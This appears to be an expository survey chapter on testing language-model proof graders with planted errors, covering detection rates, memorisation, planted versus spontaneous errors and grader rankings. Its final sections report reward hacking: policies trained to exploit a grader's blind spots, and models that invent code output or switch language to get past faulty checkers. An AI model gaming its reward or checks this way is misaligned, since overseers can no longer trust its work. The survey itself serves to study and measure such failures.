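*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) applied this rule to errors planted in research papers. It started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a major 2025 conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of every paper and, for each claim, wrote an error that would undermine it. An error could involve changes in several places to keep the paper coherent, and it had to be detectable from the text alone.

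The same two models then filtered their own errors, discarding invalid ones and those they judged too easy. A fresh copy of the model then tried to find each remaining error, and the team discarded any that it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's survived. The team then dropped the altered papers that would not compile into a readable document and kept one error per paper from each model. This left 713 test cases, 448 with an error by Gemini and 265 with one by GPT-5. Some papers appear in both groups.

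Five models had to return up to ten passages from each paper, starting with the most serious error. An answer counted if any passage matched the planted error or another part of the paper that the error affected. The team capped the length of the passages so that a model couldn't succeed by returning most of the paper. A program compared the wording, and a language model judged whether the passages matched. Of 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, this automatic check gave the same result in 246.

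The percentage of planted errors found depends on how many of the passages count:

| Model | First passage only | First three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek did best when allowed ten passages, partly because they typically returned nine, while the other models returned four or five. The measure does not penalize wrong passages. That is reasonable for a tool that assists a human reviewer, who can dismiss bad suggestions, but a grader that raises eight unfounded objections for every real one would reject almost every correct proof.

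These rates aren't comparable with the much higher 71.6% that Nguyen and colleagues report for their best reviewing system, because Xi and colleagues kept only errors that the strong model that wrote them had failed to find. This filter may also have kept some invalid errors, since those are hard to find. In a check of 59 papers, human annotators judged 53 of Gemini's errors and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid. Newer models would probably score higher, but the filter would still affect the results.

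Requiring a grader to name the planted error can also be unfair. In the divisor proof, a tester might change the bound d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, and the grader might object to a later line that no longer follows. That objection should count because it results from the planted error. For this reason, Xi and colleagues also accepted passages that the error affected indirectly. If the grader names a completely different error, an expert has to check whether the seed proof was already wrong.

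### Longer proofs

A detection rate also depends on the length of the proofs. Rameshkumar and colleagues made their one-line edits to short, medium and long proofs, and the models' accuracy at finding the bad line fell abruptly as the proofs got longer. The researchers connect this with their results on artificial puzzles, where models had to follow chains of facts and failed once the chains were long enough.

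The team also ran the test on unedited proofs, where the expected answer was "no error". Accuracy again fell abruptly with length. Rameshkumar and colleagues warn that the collection is noisy, so some of these proofs may contain real errors, and the models may also have reported errors that weren't there. Either would make accuracy fall with length.

A grader can become less accurate on longer proofs even if it reads each line equally well. Suppose it has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct line, independently of the others. It then accepts a correct proof of 16 lines, the median length in NaturalProofs, about 85% of the time. This falls to 72% at 32 lines and 37% at 100 lines. Longer proofs also make it harder for a grader to name the bad line in an edited proof, because they contain more correct lines that it might choose by mistake.

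The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models judged long proofs less reliably, but weaker evidence that they overlooked planted errors more often. To separate the two, a tester can report the detection rate and the false alarm rate for each range of proof lengths. They can also plant the same error in a short proof and in a longer version that spells out more of the routine steps.

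### Seed proofs that the grader knows

Mathematicians have checked famous proofs many times, which makes them attractive as seeds, but the grader may have seen them during training. That exposure can distort the detection rate in either direction.

A grader may catch an error planted in a famous proof by comparing the altered copy with the original from memory. If Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is changed to add 2 to the product of the primes instead of 1, the grader can flag the change without working out whether the argument still holds. It would also recognise the original as correct, which would keep its false alarm rate low. Its balanced accuracy would then be higher on famous proofs than on new ones.

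A grader that remembers the original proof may also overlook the planted error because it reads the altered line as if it were unchanged. The tester then records a miss that might not have occurred in an unfamiliar proof.

The study of translation into Lean by Gui and colleagues gives the best evidence that models restore original text. The proofs came from two public collections that models may well have seen, miniF2F and MATH-500. The table shows how often each model kept a changed number, a changed symbol or the gap left by a deleted justification, as a percentage of the cases where the judge could tell. In the rest, the model restored the original or supplied its own justification:

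| Model | Number, miniF2F | Number, MATH-500 | Symbol, miniF2F | Symbol, MATH-500 | Deleted step, miniF2F | Deleted step, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 42.6 | 59.7 |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 5.3 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 25.0 | 35.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
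| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 36.5 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 13.6 | 27.7 |
| ProofFlow | 32.6 | 24.4 | 27.0 | 20.2 | 28.6 | 32.9 |

The smallest model's high scores for deleted steps are misleading. About two thirds of the outputs that kept the gap left the whole proof empty, and excluding them lowers the model's scores to 12.9% and 39.6%.

These figures alone don't show that memory caused the reversions. The rest of each proof still pointed to the original number, so a model could have inferred it from context. The prompt also asked for Lean code that compiles, which gave the model a reason to repair a false step.

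Gui and colleagues also edited the problem statements, which helps separate the explanations. Every model kept these edits more often than edits to the proof. On miniF2F, for example, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of changed numbers in statements and 39.4% in proofs. This fits a model that adjusts the proof to match whatever statement it receives. But Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 73% to 86% of the identifiable cases even when the edit was in the statement. The team takes this as a sign that Gemini tends to recall or rederive the original problem.

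A grader has a different task from a translator, so it could miss edits at a much lower rate. It can also miss an edit in text it has not memorised. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, the judges could not have memorised the solutions, because two Qwen3.5 models wrote them for the experiment. The judges also missed the changed numbers in problems from a Turkish olympiad held in May 2026, after every model in the study had been released.

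Recent seed proofs reduce the effect of memory. Xi and colleagues used only papers that first appeared online after January 2025, although one of their five models had a stated training cutoff of March 2025. To measure the effect, a tester can plant the same kinds of error in famous proofs and in new ones of similar length and difficulty. If the grader catches many more errors in the famous proofs, it is probably recognising the edits from memory. If it catches many fewer, it is probably filling in the original text from memory. Similar rates are harder to interpret because the two effects could cancel out.

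## Whether planted errors resemble the errors models make

A detection rate measures how a grader handles flaws that a tester chose. It predicts how the grader handles spontaneous errors only if the planted errors resemble them, and a set can resemble them in one respect but not in another:

- Types: the set contains the kinds of mistake that models make.
- Level: the grader catches about the same share of planted errors as of spontaneous ones.
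- Order: the set ranks graders in the same order as spontaneous errors would.

A tester can choose between two graders if planted errors rank them correctly. Estimating how many flawed proofs will earn a reward requires knowing how often a grader misses the errors models make, which is much harder to establish.

### Types of error

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* tested ten models on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and sorted the errors into ten types. The mix of errors was similar for all ten models, and four types dominated. The table lists those four first and pairs seven of the ten types with the closest planted flaws.

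| Type in models' proofs | Meaning | Closest planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Logic violation | One step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | Wrong calculation, reversed implication |
| Hidden assumption | The proof uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | Misapplied theorem, dropped hypothesis |
| Vague argument | "Obvious" or a picture replaces a reason | Deleted justification |
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is absent | Deleted step |
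| Wrong division | The cases overlap or miss a possibility | Deleted case |
| Over-generalisation | A few checked cases stand for all | Swapped quantifier |
| Circular reasoning | The proof assumes its conclusion | Circular step |

The catalogue has a planted counterpart for each dominant type of model error, but some test sets cover these types better than others. Ospanov and colleagues' hand-made olympiad solutions contain mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems, which are close to the dominant types, whereas a program that only changes numbers produces little besides logic violations.

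How often each type of error occurs is less certain than which types occur. Human judges checked 240 of Gemini's verdicts, but only on whether each proof should pass. When they disagreed with Gemini, it had usually been too strict. For example, it counted a correct use of an unfamiliar theorem as an incomplete proof, so incomplete proofs are probably less common than reported.

Most of these types describe a fault at some point in the argument, but a proof can also fail because its whole plan is wrong. *AdvancedMathBench* classes a proof that pursues the wrong goal or misreads the problem as a strategy-level error. On its undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting failed 94 times, with 41 strategy-level errors and 26 reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and false claims. The weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B failed 177 times, with 48 strategy-level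 errors and 81 reasoning errors. Stronger models may therefore make sounder individual steps, with a larger share of their failures coming from the plan.

That pattern was observed in only two models, and an automatic verifier determined which proofs had failed. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier rejected about a fifth of the valid ones, so some of the proofs counted as failures may be valid.

Suppose a model tries to prove that 5 never divides n² + n + 1 by arguing that n(n + 1) is always even, so n² + n + 1 is always odd. Both steps are true, but the plan can't work, because an odd number such as 15 can be a multiple of 5. Changing one line of the correct proof would not produce this argument, nor would changing one line of the argument repair it.

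A tester could ask a model to write a proof that follows a bad plan. But that proof would have no seed proof differing from it in only one place, so the tester would lose the control over style and length that makes planted errors attractive.

### What surrounds the flaw

Two flaws of the same type can be very different to grade. A tester who deletes a step from a finished proof removes something true, and a capable reader can often supply it. But when a model leaves a gap, it's often because it couldn't prove that part.

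*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains many examples of the errors models make. Five models tried to prove 272 statements from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the results. One problem concerned arbitrary graphs (networks of points and lines), but models assumed the graph was finite so that their induction would end. Another required a one-to-one correspondence between two structures, and models assumed it existed instead of constructing it. The table would class both errors as hidden assumptions, but each one skips the main difficulty of the problem. Deleting a routine condition from a correct proof would get the same label but leave a much smaller gap.

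Model-written proofs also tend to contain several flaws. The experts for *AdvancedMathBench* had to read each proof to the end because minor slips often came before the error that invalidated the argument. A proof with a planted error usually has only one flaw. If a grader catches each flaw half the time, independently of the others, and rejects a proof when it catches any, it will reject 50% of proofs with one flaw and 87.5% of proofs with three. Having several flaws therefore makes model-written proofs easier for such a grader to reject.

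Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of their seven judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to be more generous to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, although the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. A planted copy has the same typesetting as its seed proof, so comparing the two can't reveal this weakness.

### Copying and silent repair

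How a grader comes to accept a flawed proof also matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders on olympiad proofs that other models had written and human experts had marked. The graders had to accept or reject each proof without a marking scheme or reference solution. Two were frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families.

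The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their miss rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while the false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative, while *AdvancedMathBench* calls it a false positive.

The team read the explanations that came with the misses and found two common patterns. In the first, the grader copied the flawed reasoning and endorsed it. GPT-OSS-120B did this with a proof that combined two inequalities in an invalid way. The *Litmus Test* paper gives a typical example of such a mistake, concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. With a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 5, this would mean 0 < −4. The subtraction looks fine to a grader that repeats it without trying any numbers.

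The second pattern was silent repair. GPT-OSS-120B accepted a proof that did not cover all the necessary cases, after inventing the missing justification.

Planted and spontaneous errors probably provoke silent repair and copying to different degrees. A planted flaw is a natural target for silent repair because restoring the original line always fixes the proof, whereas a proof with a hopeless plan may have no repair short of a new proof. Copying is probably more common with spontaneous errors, because a false step written by a language model is more likely than a random change of sign to seem plausible to a grader that is also a language model. A planted test could therefore exaggerate silent repair and understate copying. Naik and colleagues did not test this, because they planted no errors.

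They tested whether better instructions could prevent the misses. They took 200 of the marked proofs, 140 of them flawed, and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each flawed proof using a reference solution and a marking scheme. A coding agent, Claude Code, then wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for a set in which, for every flawed proof, at least one prompt would lead the model to find the described error. Another call to GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the reported error was the one GPT-5 Mini had described.

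The resulting twelve prompts together caught all but 3 of the 140 errors (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). Each prompt has its own method. One requires the grader to quote and examine a few sentences at a time, and another tells it to look for counterexamples to every stated lemma. The cleverest one makes use of silent repair by telling the grader to try to fix the proof and to reject it if it needed fixing.

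With the same prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the 140 proofs, but only about 85% of these, roughly 117, matched the description. Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in 90. The best evidence that the models can find more errors than they normally report is therefore the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which is probably too favourable because the agent tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs and the researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's descriptions.

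One prompt seems to draw on a particular proof. The agent had instructions to write general prompts, but the one about false lemmas warns about claims on splitting trees (graphs without loops) and explains what removing an edge from a star does. A grader with that hint would have an advantage on any proof in the set that contains this mistake.

With these prompts, the grader also rejects many correct proofs. On the full set of 1,000 marked proofs, it rejected 37.3% of the correct ones when given the prompt that produced the most false alarms. Running all twelve prompts and rejecting a proof if any of them led to a rejection would produce all of these false alarms and probably more. The strictest prompt told the grader to assume the proof was wrong, and the grader still found only 108 of the 140 described errors.

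Naik and colleagues therefore ran another search for prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting method makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did not work as well, which suggests that using different prompts helps more than repeating one.

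### The level of detection

If planted errors are to predict the level of detection, there has to be a level to predict. The results for GPT-5.2 on three collections of model-written proofs show how much that level varies:

| Source of the proofs | Version of GPT-5.2 | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems, Naik and colleagues | High reasoning | 5% |
| University and doctoral-exam problems, *AdvancedMathBench* | Highest reasoning | 35% |
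| University problems, Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% |

The collections differ in their graders' prompts as well as their mathematics, and only the judges in the last row had marking schemes. Naik and colleagues counted any proof scoring below 7 out of 7 as flawed, while Gonzalez and colleagues counted any scoring below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 had a low miss rate on the olympiad proofs, but its false alarm rate there was at least 14%.

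Detection rates also depend on how the proofs were chosen. To build its set of 888 expert-labelled proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. This avoids spending expert time on easy cases, which provide little information. But it makes the set harder to grade than a model's ordinary output, particularly for Intern-S2, which accepted 61% of the flawed proofs. A much higher detection rate on planted errors than on this set would therefore not necessarily mean that the planted errors were too easy to find.

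A grader can also miss many errors even when its overall pass rate is close to that of experts. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest of the seven judges, passing 72.2%. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. In every 100 proofs, it wrongly accepted about 13 and wrongly rejected about 8, and these mistakes partly cancelled out in its pass rate. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of the flawed proofs.

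Graders' leniency also varies by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because they deducted points for missing steps that specialists leave out. A set of proofs with planted errors drawn only from olympiad number theory would not reveal either tendency.

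Graders in these studies sometimes reject a flawed proof without correctly identifying the error. *AdvancedMathBench* used GPT-OSS-120B to compare each grader's explanation with the experts' account of the error. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% with an adequate explanation. Across the eleven graders, requiring an adequate explanation lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 points. Planted errors make this check easier because the tester already knows where the flaw is. With spontaneous errors, somebody has to find the flaw first, so the experts' annotations make this collection valuable.

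The types of error that graders miss may help in matching planted sets to real ones, but the number of misses of each type also depends on how many such errors the set contained. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 had reasoning errors, 25 had structural errors such as unfinished arguments, and 11 had strategy-level errors. The last figure alone doesn't show that bad plans are easy to spot. If 10% of the flawed proofs had strategy-level errors, the grader missed these at about the same rate as the others.

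The errors GPT-5.5 makes as a prover are also a poor guide to the errors it misses as a grader. Only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs had structural errors, yet it overlooked 25 such errors in the proofs it graded. A tester therefore can't choose which flaws to plant based on the errors in the grader's own proofs.

None of these three collections contains planted errors. For a direct comparison, a tester would give the same grader, with the same prompt, proofs of the same problems, some with planted errors and some with errors that models made on their own. An expert would sort the errors in both sets by type, so that the tester could see whether detection rates differ for errors of the same type or only because the two sets have different mixes of types.

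### A close match that failed

The clearest warning against relying on matched error types comes from an experiment on self-correction. Models trained by reinforcement learning often notice and fix their own mistakes while solving a problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this skill with less computation by showing models worked solutions with planted errors and corrections.

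They used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step and to solve a 4 × 4 Sudoku by always filling a cell that had only one possible number left. For each task, they trained one version of each model on only correct solutions and another on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random places.

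Each planted error was followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. In the calculation of 1234 × 5678, for example, one step is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. The altered solution gave 106252, a mistake in carrying, then "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. The training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction but not the wrong sum, so that it wouldn't learn to make the mistake.

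To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers trained models on correct multiplications, read the mistakes these models made, and wrote a program to imitate them. Half of the errors the program planted in additions were carrying mistakes, and most of the others changed one or two digits. To test the program, the researchers took 100 wrong solutions from each model trained only on correct ones and drew 10,000 errors from the program for the step where each solution first went wrong. The model's exact mistake was among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3.

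This test is fairly easy to pass, because a five-digit number has only about 45 variants that differ from it in one digit, and 10,000 draws will include nearly all of them. But the team also measured how often the program produced the exact mistake. For Qwen2.5, the probability was above 15% in 70% of cases, which is a close match for a program that could have written any wrong number.

Training on these errors still helped little. On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but not at all for Gemma 3.

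To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off immediately after the first error and let the trained model continue. Some solutions contained a planted error, and others an error that had come from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions. The model recognised the error if its next words were the admission. Three of the results were:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
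|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The steepest fall, from 94% to 8%, was on Sudoku, but the coverage figures of over 95% come from multiplication. The fall for Gemma 3 on multiplication is better evidence, because the program had covered 99% of that model's mistakes on that task.

Recognising an error was also easier than correcting it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of the model-made ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake.

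Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's errors depend on their context, and that covering the same set of errors isn't enough. A simple explanation for the multiplication results would be that a random planted error usually lands on a step the model can do. If the model calculates 96252 and the planted number is 106252, the mismatch is obvious. The model's own errors occur at steps it gets wrong, so when it redoes one of those steps it gets the same wrong number. The program can plant an identical error, but rarely where the model's own calculation would agree with it.

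This account can't explain everything, since Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the model-made errors in multiplication. It also fits Sudoku less well. The team chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, but recognition collapsed there too.

The experiment doesn't show that planted errors are a bad test for proof graders. The models were tiny and had to detect errors that a near-copy of themselves had made while continuing the same solution. A grader usually reads a finished proof by a different model and is told to look for mistakes. The researchers also used planted errors for training rather than testing. A model trained on planted errors can learn to recognise them by a shortcut that fails elsewhere, but a grader that hasn't been trained on them has had no chance to learn that shortcut.

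The warning matters most when the grader and the policy come from the same family of models, since they are more likely to make the same mistakes. It also applies to anyone who trains a grader on planted errors and then tests it on more of them.

An older experiment with a separate critic is more encouraging. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code using examples into which human contractors had inserted bugs. They tested it on both inserted bugs and mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally. Reviewers preferred the model's critiques of the natural mistakes to human ones 63% of the time. Some of what the critic learned from inserted bugs must have carried over, but a preference between critiques is not a detection rate, so the result is weak evidence on whether the two kinds of bug are equally hard to find.

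Wu and colleagues considered using a language model to write more natural errors. In early trials, the mistakes were often labeled as mistakes in the text or looked implausible. Careful examples in the prompt might fix this, but the work would then resemble writing the error program by hand.

### The order of graders

A planted set that gives the wrong level can still put graders in the right order. Whether it does depends partly on the mix of types. Suppose grader A catches 95% of calculation errors and 40% of missing steps, and grader B catches 70% of both. The rates are the same for planted and spontaneous errors, and only the mix differs:

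| Mix of errors | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% calculations, 20% missing steps | 84% | 70% |
| 20% calculations, 80% missing steps | 51% | 70% |

A tester whose program mostly changes numbers would choose grader A, which would be the worse choice for a policy that mostly skips steps. Reporting the catch rate for each type of error, and weighting the rates by how often the policy makes each type, would fix this, but only if the grader catches planted and spontaneous errors of the same type equally often. The experiment by Wu and colleagues is a reason to check that first.

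Software engineers have already studied the order question for test suites. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults from five open-source programs to test whether suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults. They found that such suites do, even after controlling for how much of the program each suite ran.

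For 73% of the real faults, a test suite that caught the fault also detected more mutants than a similar suite that missed it. Another 17% had no such link to mutants, and these included faults in the algorithm itself. Planted errors in proofs would probably miss similar kinds of errors, since a wrong algorithm is more like a wrong plan for a proof than a wrong line. The comparison is limited because a test suite runs the program and gives the same result each time, while a grader reads text and can be persuaded by it.

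*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) compares planted faults with real ones using language models, though the task is again not proof grading. The researchers plant faults in working data pipelines, which are chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. An agent sees a symptom, such as a daily revenue figure of $124 million that should be $127 million, and has to trace it to the cause, in this case exchange rates that are a day out of date. The 21 kinds of planted fault include missing values, duplicate records and renamed columns. The researchers also collected real incidents from public code repositories.

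Three underlying models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on real ones, although the two sets contained a different mix of faults. This is only mild support for using planted errors to choose between graders, because two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six. An order is also easier to preserve when the models differ widely. The seven proprietary models in the main test found between 19.5% and 68.8% of the causes, and models that far apart would probably keep their order on almost any set of faults.

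Kwok and colleagues also found that agents could identify some planted faults without inspecting the evidence. In the main test, 75 correct answers lacked adequate support, meaning the agent had not inspected the evidence for its answer, and all 75 involved faults that raised an explicit error. All 105 correct answers about silent faults, such as the exchange-rate example, had adequate support. In a pilot test with renamed columns, the error message exposed the offending column, and GPT-5 named the cause every time but rarely traced it. A planted error in a proof can likewise raise the detection rate if the next line contradicts it.

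The ranking of graders may differ even between two sets of spontaneous errors. *AdvancedMathBench* reports scores for its eleven graders on all 888 proofs and on 91 proofs of doctoral-exam problems. The score combines the share of valid proofs accepted with the share of flawed proofs rejected for adequate reasons. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting came second on the full set and eighth on the 91 proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

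With only 91 proofs, some of these moves must be chance, but they set a useful standard for planted errors. If two collections of real model errors agree only loosely on how graders rank, a planted set that agrees equally well with one of them does no worse than another real collection would. A tester can check this by giving at least five graders both the planted set and some expert-marked proofs from the intended policy, then comparing the two rankings. Two unrelated rankings of five graders would match exactly only once in 120 times.

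## What training does to a grader's blind spots

Tests with planted or spontaneous errors use a fixed set of proofs. During training the proofs change, because the policy learns to write more of the kinds the grader accepts. A flaw that appears in one proof in a hundred barely affects a detection rate measured before training, but if the grader accepts that flaw, training can make it the most common one in the policy's output.

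### A model of selection

Sort the policy's proofs of one problem into kinds, and suppose that training reinforces only the proofs the grader accepts. Each round then multiplies the share of every kind by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

new share of kind i = sᵢaᵢ / (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ).

Here sᵢ is the current share of kind i and aᵢ is the rate at which the grader accepts proofs of that kind. The denominator is the share of all proofs that the grader accepts, so a kind's share grows when its acceptance rate is above average. After t rounds, its share is proportional to its starting share times aᵢᵗ.

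Take a hard problem that the policy almost never solves. Only 0.1% of its proofs are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of those. Another 98.9% contain ordinary flaws, of which the grader accepts 5%. The last 1% share one rare flaw that the grader usually overlooks, so it accepts 90% of them too. The shares then develop as follows:

| Round | Correct | Ordinary flaws | Rare flaw | Share of all proofs accepted | Detection rate on flawed proofs |
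|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 83.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 21.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 1.5% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 11.4% |

The grader is the same in every row. It rejects 95% of proofs with ordinary flaws and accepts 90% of proofs with the rare flaw. Its detection rate falls from 94% to 11% because the policy has almost stopped writing proofs with ordinary flaws.

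Testing the grader before training would probably not reveal the blind spot. Among 200 flawed proofs sampled from the starting policy, only about two would contain the rare flaw, and a set of planted errors might contain none. Training would also appear to go well. The acceptance rate rises from 6% to 89%, and correct proofs do become 90 times as common, but about 91% of the proofs the grader accepts at the end are wrong.

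### When correct proofs win

As ordinary flaws become less common, correct proofs and the rare flaw take over their share of the output. Each round multiplies the ratio of the rare flaw to correct proofs by the ratio of their acceptance rates. In the example the acceptance rates are equal, so the flaw stays ten times as common as correct proofs however long training goes on. If the grader accepted the flaw only 70% of the time, correct proofs would overtake it after ten rounds, but after three rounds the flaw would still make up 80% of the output.

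False alarms matter more when a grader has a blind spot than when its misses are random. If the grader accepted every proof with the rare flaw but rejected 10% of the correct ones, the ratio of flawed proofs to correct ones would grow by a ninth every round.

The starting shares matter just as much. Suppose the problem is easier, so that half of the policy's proofs are correct, 49.5% have ordinary flaws and 0.5% have the rare one. With the original acceptance rates, three rounds leave 99% correct proofs and 1% with the rare flaw. Training has succeeded, yet the detection rate on flawed proofs has again fallen to about 11%, because nearly all the remaining flaws are of the kind the grader misses. A low detection rate after training therefore does not show that the policy exploited the grader. The two cases differ in the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, which is 91% on the hard problem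 and 1% on the easier one.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a related contest. The model is rewarded for claiming that a statement is derivable, whether or not it is, and the success rate of the honest alternative is measured.

Making the grader stricter does not necessarily help. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a proof grader that accepts a proof only if it finds no error in any of eight reviews. If the acceptance rates in the example applied to each review independently, proofs with ordinary flaws would almost never pass all eight, while correct proofs and proofs with the rare flaw would each pass 43% of the time. Proofs with the rare flaw would therefore reach 91% of the output after one round instead of three.

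### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes the policy supplies unlimited proofs, but a real run samples only a few. With groups of 16 proofs, the size Qu and colleagues used, the rare flaw would appear in about one group in seven and a correct proof in about one in 63. A single pass through the training problems could easily reinforce the flaw on a given problem without rewarding a correct proof of it.

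The model also treats each problem separately, but a policy trains on thousands. Training on easier problems may make correct proofs of the hard one more common, and a flaw that is rewarded in one proof may spread to others. The formula assumes that the kinds of flaw are fixed, but a policy can start to write flaws it never wrote before.

Finally, training doesn't copy accepted proofs. It adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process mathematically (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward). They assume that the grader accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, and that its verdicts never change. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They show that q grows exactly when

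(h − g)·(g − r) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The vectors h, g and r are the directions in parameter space that make accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses more likely, respectively. The first term measures whether learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also makes the policy more likely to write accepted errors. It can be negative, in which case ordinary learning works against the errors. The second term is never negative and grows as errors become more common, so frequent errors tend to reinforce themselves.

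The simplest policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds and produces each kind with probability proportional to e raised to that number. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of errors grows whenever errors make up more than half of the accepted proofs. In the worked example, they start well above half. If the grader accepted every correct proof, every proof with the rare flaw, and nothing else, only about 0.35% of this policy's proofs would be correct when the grader accepted 90% of them. The selection formula gives about 9%, so it may overestimate the share of correct proofs on hard problems. A language model has billions of shared parameters, and its first term could be much larger or smaller than −1.

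Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every response, reward and gradient. If all accepted responses are correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but the grader gives the same rewards in both, training runs identically and leaves the same record. The theorem doesn't cover a mathematician who reads the proofs, since their knowledge is additional information. Moya and colleagues get such information by auditing some of the accepted responses, and they use the results to add a correction to the updates. In their experiment with a language model, the reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed that trend.

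### Why the overall error rate is a poor guide

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) put known faults into an exact checker and trained models against it. The models solved arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the checker without the faults.

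Faulty rejections mostly delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to get past it by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive words that confused the program identifying the language. Random mistakes in either direction also caused little more than delay.

Faulty acceptances that the models could trigger did more damage. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives a final accuracy of 85.6% with the sound checker. With a checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models' accuracy stopped improving too early and ended at 64.3%. With one that accepted any response containing "python", it collapsed to 0.6%.

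The reason for the difference is visible in the responses. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. To get "python" into its answers, the model started writing code it could not run, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. The true advantage compares a response with its group, as GRPO does, but uses the sound checker's scores.

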